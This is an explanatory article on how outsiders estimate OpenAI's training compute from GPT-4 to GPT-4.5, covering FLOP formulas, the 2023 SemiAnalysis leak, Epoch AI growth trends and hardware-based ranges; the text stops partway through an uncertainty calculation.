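# OpenAI's training compute from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

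## What training compute is and how outsiders estimate it

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, and GPT is its main line of language models, which are programs that learn to write text from very large amounts of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make such a model. It grew by large steps up to GPT-4.5 and then probably fell with GPT-5. OpenAI has published no compute figure for any of the three, so outsiders have to infer from indirect evidence how much compute changed from one model to the next, and even whether it rose or fell with GPT-5.

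Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state speeds.

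### Stages of training, and the spending around them

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the training software adjusts the model to make such answers more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, has learned through RL to work through a problem at length before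 it answers. RL needs a pretrained model to start from, because a model with random settings would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*).

A released model's training compute is the total FLOP of its final training run, including both pretraining and post-training. Some sources count differently. Epoch AI's database, for example, gives pretraining compute in the main figure and lists fine-tuning in a separate column. For older models, this made almost no difference. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found that one post-training step for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. Post-training makes up a larger share of the total for reasoning models. In an analysis of compute-based policy, Epoch AI estimated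 that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. It also found that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a figure for pretraining alone soon leaves out much of the total.

Developers also use compute on models they never release. Before a final run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and carry out what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which are experiments to prepare for the final run. R&D compute includes this work and the final run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, with 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. They found 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had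 to disclose their spending when they went public. These percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Since final runs account for a minority of the spending, a company can spend more on compute in the same year that it trains its flagship model with less.

### What OpenAI stopped publishing

Outsiders did not have to estimate GPT-3's training compute, because OpenAI published the full calculation. In an appendix, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, multiplies 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion training tokens and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

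Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset make-up, citing competition and safety. Some of its graphs show compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. The report therefore gives compute only in relative terms, as when it states that OpenAI predicted one measure of GPT-4's performance from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 entry in an index of developers' transparency, gave the model a score of zero for disclosure of data size. Every FLOP figure for an OpenAI flagship from GPT-4 onward is an outside estimate.

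### Counting parameters and tokens

The most direct method of estimation uses the same formula as the GPT-3 appendix:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once per token and adds the result to a running sum, making two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes about four operations per parameter because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer needs two calculations of roughly the same size as its forward one, one for its own weights and one for the error signal it passes back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

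Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The formula counts only these active parameters, because the others add no compute for that token. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion tokens, this gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an overestimate by a factor of about 31. Rumours about the size of a closed model often leave unclear whether the number refers to total or active parameters.

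The formula also leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. The omission is minor at ordinary lengths. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published details, the JRC compared the simple formula (3.8 × 10²⁵) with a full calculation (4.06 × 10²⁵) and found a difference of about 6%.

In RL, the model first generates the text it learns from, and generating each token takes an additional forward pass. If the model learns from every token it generates, the factor is about eight instead of six.

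### Counting chips and time

The other direct method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because some calculations cannot start before others finish. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and the JRC gives 20–60%. Utilization is lower in RL because much of it consists of generating text, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for RL in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about this number.

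A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (in training, usually BF16) or more coarsely in 8 bits (FP8). According to the JRC, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. For the Nvidia H800, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in BF16 and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in FP8. Epoch AI counts an operation in either format as one FLOP, so two runs on the same chips for the same number of days can differ by up to a factor of two in FLOP because of the format alone. An outsider who knows the chips and the days may well not know the format. Estimates from the parameter-and-token formula don't depend on the format.

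An invented example shows both methods at work. A model has 50 billion active parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer ran 2,000 chips for 45 days, or 3.9 million seconds, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and a utilization of 40%. The second formula gives 2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two agree, as they should if all the inputs are right. Here is what happens to the answer when they are not:

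| What the estimator assumed | What was true | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion active parameters | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | half the true figure |
| 40% utilization | 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | twice the true figure |
| BF16 | FP8, at twice the peak speed | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | half the true figure |
| 50 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens | 100 billion and 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | a quarter of the true figure |

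Both formulas only multiply their inputs, so a factor-of-two error in one input produces a factor-of-two error in the result. Two such errors produce a factor-of-four error if they go in the same direction and cancel if they go in opposite directions. Comparisons between models are less reliable than single estimates, because if one model's figure is too high by a factor of two and another's is too low by the same factor, the ratio between them is off by a factor of four. With an error that large, a model estimated to have used ten times as much compute as another would still have used more, but an estimated twofold gap could easily be reversed.

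### How precise the estimates are

The direct methods work well when developers publish the inputs. For 23 models in Epoch AI's data where both calculations were possible, the JRC found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Developers can estimate their own compute more accurately. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects a company's own estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

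Outsiders looking at a closed model are in a much worse position, and Epoch AI marks its database entries accordingly. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. A Speculative entry of 10²⁵ FLOP thus covers everything from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. The label describes whichever is least certain among compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure can be better than its label. Epoch AI's own example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, where the estimate rests on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. (In a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI sorts estimates into high-precision, low-precision and speculative, and there GPT-4 lands in the middle group.)

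Developers sometimes publish a bound that helps constrain outside estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's December 2026 statement that most of its recent models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A commenter pointed out that the company's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

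### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When there aren't even rumours about a model's size and hardware, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from test results. It collects scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

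Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating it as if it were unknown. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The held-out models that Epoch AI lists all come from developers who publish their models' details (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama), and it is not obvious that the method is as accurate for OpenAI's models.

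The method assumes that the unknown model turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the known ones did. Training techniques keep improving, so a newer model scores higher with the same compute, and the curve overestimates how much it used. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no benchmark-based figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it considered the model too recent for the comparison.

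This assumption fails for reasoning models. Reasoning training raises scores by much more per FLOP than pretraining does, and the long chains of reasoning these models write when answering raise scores further without using any training compute. Suppose the invented model above goes through RL on 500 billion tokens of its own text. At eight FLOP per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 7%. If its scores then match those of ordinary models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate from the curve is more than nine times too high. Epoch AI therefore gave no specific estimate for o1 or its successor o3. It argued only that they probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the hardware for it. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so its scores are little help in estimating its training compute.

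### Effective compute

The same improvement in techniques that spoils the benchmark method has led people to use a second quantity, which they sometimes fail to distinguish from the first:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency gain

Physical compute is the number of FLOP used. The efficiency gain is how many times as many FLOP an older method would have needed for the same result. Because the gain is measured against an older method, effective compute always refers to a baseline, such as "the methods behind GPT-4". The blogger tmychow uses the concept in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* to compare GPT-4 with GPT-4.5, which came out two years later. He assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, which gives a gain of 4 × 4 = 16 over the two years.

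With that 16-fold gain, "ten times GPT-4" can describe two very different training runs. If it means ten times the physical compute, measured in FLOP, the effective compute is 10 × 16 = 160 times GPT-4's. If it means ten times the effective compute, the developer needed only 10 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.63 times as many FLOP as GPT-4 took. The first run would take 16 times as much chip capacity, electricity and money as the second.

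The efficiency gain is an uncertain estimate because small differences in the yearly rate compound. If efficiency triples each year instead of quadrupling, the gain over two years is 9-fold instead of 16-fold. A model with ten times GPT-4's effective compute would then have needed 1.1 times GPT-4's FLOP, instead of fewer FLOP than GPT-4.

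## GPT-4's compute and the growth it led people to expect, 2020 to 2023

Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly 70 times what it had used for GPT-3 less than three years earlier. People usually describe the compute of later OpenAI models as a multiple of GPT-4's, so any error in this number carries over to the estimates for those models.

### The leak behind the estimate

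Almost everything outsiders know about GPT-4's training comes from one report. In July 2023, four months after the model's release, Patel and Wong (2023) described its design and training in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, using information they said they had gathered from many sources. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published the report and limited the technical part to paying subscribers. The details leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin within a day, according to the news site The Decoder (2023). OpenAI has not confirmed them.

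The leaked details describe a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. It has 16 experts (interchangeable blocks of the network) of about 111 billion parameters each, and every token passes through two of them. Two experts make 222 billion parameters, and the parts of the network that all tokens share add about 55 billion, which gives roughly 280 billion active parameters. The model learned from about 13 trillion tokens. That number counts a text again each time the model went through it, as the formula requires, because a second pass takes as much compute as the first. The parameter-and-token formula then gives:

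6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using all 1.8 trillion parameters instead of only the active ones would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times too high. Patel and Wong explain that OpenAI would build a model that leaves most of its parameters idle because a chip must load every parameter in use from memory to write one token. They calculate that even a system of eight H100 chips could not run an ordinary trillion-parameter model fast enough for a live assistant, and they put the practical limit for such a system at around 300 billion parameters.

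The other route goes through the hardware. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that preceded the H100, for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. tmychow takes 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and a utilization of 33%:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results agree to within 10%, but this is weak confirmation because both sets of inputs come from the same report, and the utilization figure is probably not a separate measurement. The leaked text gives utilization as 32% to 36%. Engineers usually calculate utilization by dividing the FLOP from the parameter-and-token formula by what the chips could have done at peak speed. For 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 A100s, that gives 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run, which matches the leaked range. Whoever compiled the figures seems to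 have derived utilization from the first calculation, in which case using it to estimate compute just recovers the original FLOP figure.

A looser check avoids this circularity by replacing the leaked utilization with the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. At that utilization, 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days would perform between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked chip count and duration are therefore consistent with the leaked parameter and token counts. This makes it less likely that a figure was garbled, but the sources could still have been wrong about the whole run.

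Inflection, another AI developer, disclosed that it used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2 and later reported that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection may have taken its figure for GPT-4's compute from the same leak.

Epoch AI calculated its own figure, 2.1 × 10²⁵, from the hardware and the duration. Its database gives this the widest error band, a factor of 31 either way. The band is far wider than the 10% difference between the two calculations because it allows for the chance that the leak is wrong. If the leak is right, the error is probably well below a factor of two. No better information has come out since. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used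 90 to 100 days for the length of GPT-4's run.

### A hundredfold for each version number

GPT-4 followed two earlier jumps in the series:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 300 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 |

Only the GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI. The GPT-2 figure is a round number from *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The article equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs. If GPT-2 actually took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the first multiple in the table falls to about 150.

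People inside and outside OpenAI summed up these jumps in an informal rule that each whole version number means about 100 times the compute. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* transcribes a recorded conversation among OpenAI staff, one of whom calls this a convention the company used, with each major number "as a 100x increment". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told an audience at the University of Tokyo that each number had meant very nearly 100 times. A half number means about 10 times, not 50, because increases in compute multiply and two tenfold increases make 100.

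Altman and his staff described the rule in hindsight, in 2025. But OpenAI apparently had such a target earlier, since Patel and Wong reported in 2023 that the company had wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though by the leaked figures it scaled up only about 70-fold.

The rule also makes sense only for physical compute. If efficiency tripled each year, it rose about 22-fold in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-4's effective compute was about 1,500 times GPT-3's.

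Applying the rule to GPT-4 gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a "GPT-4.5" and 2 × 10²⁷ for a "GPT-5". Starting from GPT-3 and multiplying by 100 twice gives 3 × 10²⁷ for GPT-5. Transformer rounds the GPT-5 figure down to 10²⁷. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would require some 800,000 H100s running for months, given that an H100 does about three times the work of an A100.

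Executives at OpenAI and Microsoft encouraged large expectations. In September 2024 the head of OpenAI Japan, Tadao Nagasaki, showed a conference audience a chart on which a model called "GPT Next", planned for that year, stood far above GPT-4, and he spoke of a factor of 100 in performance. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had shown a similar picture in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) reports both presentations and OpenAI's explanation a few days later that the Japanese chart was only illustrative. Neither the chart nor OpenAI tied Nagasaki's factor to an amount of compute, but a listener who knew the rule of 100 could easily have taken it for a compute figure.

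The rule doesn't specify how long each step should take. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would have meant a hundredfold increase in training compute in eight months, although the previous step was smaller and took almost three years.

### Four to five times a year

The standard estimate of how fast training compute is growing comes from Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024). It uses compute figures for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in a similar analysis two years earlier. A model counts as notable if it appeared in a highly cited paper, set a record on a recognized benchmark, had historical importance or reached many users. "Frontier" models are those that were among the ten largest by training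 compute when they were released.

The method is a straight-line fit on a logarithmic scale. Growth by a constant factor each year looks like a curve that shoots upward when plotted directly, but the logarithm of the compute then rises by the same amount every year and forms a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (release date in years)

The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b, so a slope of 0.6 means about fourfold growth and a slope of 0.7 means about fivefold. To get an error range, Epoch AI used the bootstrap. Many times, it drew a new set of models at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line. The interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting slopes.

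Epoch AI ran the fit on several groups of models:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent years only | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |
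| OpenAI's flagship GPT models only | not stated | 10.9× | 4.0–62.6 |

"Four to five times a year" summarizes the first five rows. The last row shows much faster growth for OpenAI, but it is based on only five models, and Epoch AI considers it too noisy to use. Epoch AI adds that a line that flattens over time would fit those models better. The last two steps support this. Training compute grew by a factor in the hundreds from GPT-2 to GPT-3, in little more than a year. It then grew 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 over 2.8 years, or 4.5 times a year, which is in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

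The intervals understate the real uncertainty because resampling measures how much the slope depends on which models are in the data, but treats each compute figure as correct. The estimates also depend on the analyst's choices. The 4.2× a year for recent frontier models excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3×. For notable models since February 2022 alone, the central estimate is 4.4× a year, but the interval runs from 1.5× to 11.8×, so the data could not have revealed a recent change in the growth rate.

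Epoch AI also checked whether the rate would have led from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2023. Starting from 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ by GPT-4's release date, and growth of 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ lies between them. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, also falls between the two projections for its release date. This is a weak test, because both models were in the data used to calculate the rate. A forecaster using only models from before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier ones. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range that also includes GPT-4.

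Developers kept up this pace in three ways. In a separate analysis of frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew by 1.69× a year, the length of runs by 1.53× and the speed of each chip by 1.41×, while utilization hardly changed. Run length cannot keep growing for long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2020 to longer runs and describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. It estimates that run length grows by about 1.4× a year, and at that rate a 100-day run like GPT-4's would become a year-long one in under four years. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

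Later revisions have barely changed the estimate. The current one, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. This estimate is based on the five largest models, rather than the ten used in the 2024 paper.

The rule of 100 doesn't include dates, but they can be estimated from the growth rate. At 5× a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, and at 4× it takes 3.3. Counting from GPT-4, a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have arrived between January and July 2026. A new version every two years would have required tenfold growth each year, which You called unrealistic when he spoke to Transformer. He thought one every three years might be feasible.

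### The models of 2024

OpenAI's next releases did not continue this growth in training compute. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, improved on GPT-4 and were cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵. It inferred both numbers from benchmark scores, so they are probably too high for models this new. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead used a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, which is half to two and a half times GPT-4's compute.

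The lower part of that range looks more likely. tmychow puts models of GPT-4o's generation at a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size, relying on estimates based on their prices and output speed. Suppose GPT-4o had a quarter of GPT-4's active parameters, or 70 billion. To reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have needed to train on about 90 trillion tokens, seven times as many as GPT-4. To reach 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have needed 24 trillion, a much more ordinary increase. This argument depends on the accuracy of the size estimate, and a quarter of the total parameters need not mean a quarter of the active ones.

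Other developers' best models also stayed near GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the largest training runs kept growing at about 5× a year. The two trends differ because the growth estimate ranks models by compute alone, and some of the largest models weren't among the best. The industry-wide growth rate can therefore hold even when the training compute of one company's flagship model doesn't increase.

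If training compute had grown by a factor of four to five each year, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have appeared between August and November 2024. OpenAI released no model trained with that much compute in 2024. Its next large training run produced GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4.

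## GPT-4.5 and the estimate of ten times GPT-4, 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Outsiders commonly put its training compute at ten times GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. Its staff used the number ten in several ways when discussing the model, but never as a direct comparison of training FLOP. Epoch AI's hardware estimates are better evidence. Its ranges for the number of chips and the length of the training run imply roughly 7 to 22 times GPT-4's compute, with the middle near 13. "About ten times" is therefore a fair round number, though possibly a little low.

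### How OpenAI trained the model

The fullest first-hand account of the run is a video OpenAI published in April 2025, in which Altman talks to three people who worked on the model: Alex Paino, Daniel Selsam and Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes on the video, contains many of the relevant quotations.

The project began about two years before the conversation, when the staff knew that a large new cluster (chips wired together to work on one task) was coming. The goal was a model "10x smarter" than GPT-4. The team prepared for about a year before the run and did several very large derisking runs in that time. Researchers tested proposed improvements on progressively larger models, because some changes help a small model but not a large one. Six to nine months before the run, the people who designed the model and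 the people who ran the machines began to plan the two together. The project took hundreds of people and, according to one speaker, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI spread the run over several. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own share of the text, and all the chips combine their results before the next update to the weights. Doing this across clusters is harder because the links between them are slower than the links inside one, and a fault anywhere can hold up everything else. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4, and that it had to change how the system tracked the state of the run.

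OpenAI started the run with known problems unsolved because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. Chips and network equipment failed often in the first weeks, as they tend to with a new generation of hardware. At one point, the team's status tracker showed an estimated training time of about two years. The estimate fell as engineers fixed the causes of failure, and some changes they made to the model's training during the run helped more than they had expected.

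One fault was a crash that occurred only once in every hundred or thousand updates. The team had several unexplained bugs at the time and voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. OpenAI runs mostly its own routines on the chips and uses PyTorch's for minor operations, and its run used a part of the PyTorch code that few other users reach. When an engineer corrected the error, the other bugs disappeared too, although their symptoms had looked unrelated.

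The speakers also said that OpenAI had mainly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 it was short of some kinds of training data. A developer that runs out of good text can still use more FLOP by enlarging the model or repeating the text, but each FLOP improves the model less. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) also reported that models already used nearly all the data on the public internet. Selsam expected researchers to respond with many small gains in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. According to a summary of the video by the software company ZenML, scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute, still held at the new size.

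### Orion and the name GPT-5

OpenAI called the model Orion internally. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman confirmed the name in a post two weeks before the release and, in the same post, said the model would be the company's last without chain-of-thought reasoning.

OpenAI probably first meant Orion to be GPT-5. Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), published in the Wall Street Journal that December, described it that way. By then the project had been going for 18 months, and Microsoft had expected the model by mid-2024, according to TechSpot's account of the article. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and new problems had appeared each time. The day before the model's release, Fortune reported that Orion was initially supposed to be GPT-5, citing two former employees. Epoch AI also considers this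 likely.

The naming convention that OpenAI's staff described in the April video fits less well with a plan to call Orion GPT-5. If a whole version number means a hundredfold increase in compute, a project that aimed for a tenfold increase was "GPT-4.5" from the start. But the staff described the convention after the company had chosen the name, and a hundredfold increase was out of reach in 2024. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would need about 19 months to perform the required 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI did plan to call Orion GPT-5, it was willing to use that name for a model with far less compute than the convention requires.

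Disappointing results may have decided the matter. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI employees found the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck*. Seetharaman's sources said that Orion at best performed better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

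OpenAI reportedly did several training runs, which also affects how to count the compute. Any large run that it abandoned is part of its R&D compute, and counts toward GPT-4.5's training compute only if the final run continued from it. OpenAI has not said whether it did.

### What OpenAI stated

OpenAI declined to give GPT-4.5's size or compute at release. In the launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), it called the model its "largest and best model for chat yet" and attributed the improvement to more compute and data along with better architecture and optimization. The post ends by saying that novel capabilities come with "every new order of magnitude of compute". OpenAI gave no baseline for this remark and didn't state that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, though a reader would naturally infer it. If the remark is about GPT-4.5, it most plausibly refers to physical compute,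 since the post lists the improvements in method separately.

The more specific statement was in the system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI's original card (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI could now get GPT-4's results with less than a tenth of GPT-4's FLOP. Such a gain would be unremarkable, because efficiency that improves three- to fourfold a year rises 9- to 16-fold in two years. The statement does not include the number of FLOP used to train GPT-4.5.

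The same sentence began "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI removed that line within hours of the release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet* (2025). In the introduction on its current web page for the card, *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI calls the model its "largest and most knowledgeable" and gives no tenfold figure there.

The speakers in the April conversation probably used "10x smarter" to mean that GPT-4's methods would have needed ten times GPT-4's compute to produce a model as good as GPT-4.5. This is a third quantity, effective compute. Intelligence itself has no unit in which one model can have ten times as much as another.

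If efficiency did rise 9- to 16-fold, reaching ten times GPT-4's effective compute would have taken no more than about 1.1 times its physical compute. GPT-4.5 must have taken more. Even 40,000 H100s at 40% utilization could do that much computation in 17 days, so a run of that size would not have taken months or several clusters. Either the staff used "10x" loosely, or OpenAI's pretraining efficiency improved much less than the general rate suggests. A smaller gain for pretraining alone is plausible, because general estimates of algorithmic progress can include better data and post-training. If pretraining efficiency rose only 1.5-fold, for example, ten times the effective compute would take almost seven times the physical compute.

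### Estimating from the hardware

Epoch AI used the number of chips and the length of the training run to estimate what OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.5, because it had better evidence for these than for FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another outsider's estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The staff's account is consistent with these dates. They said the project began around April 2023 and took a year to prepare, so training would have started in spring 2024.

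An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak in the 16-bit format BF16. At 40% utilization, the two low ends together give:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the two high ends give:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (1.43 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Measured against GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, that is 6 times at the bottom and 27 times at the top.

This spread is wider than Epoch AI's ranges justify. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so there is a one in ten chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a one in ten chance that the run was shorter than 90 days. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a hundred. A small cluster is more likely to go with a run of medium length, in which case the errors partly cancel.

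To combine the ranges properly, one can treat each as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The cluster range spans a factor of 2.5, or 0.46 on either side of its middle in natural logarithms. The duration range spans a factor of 1.8, or 0.30 on either side. Multiplying the extremes amounts to adding these half-widths, which gives 0.76. Independent errors instead combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

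√(0.46² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.55

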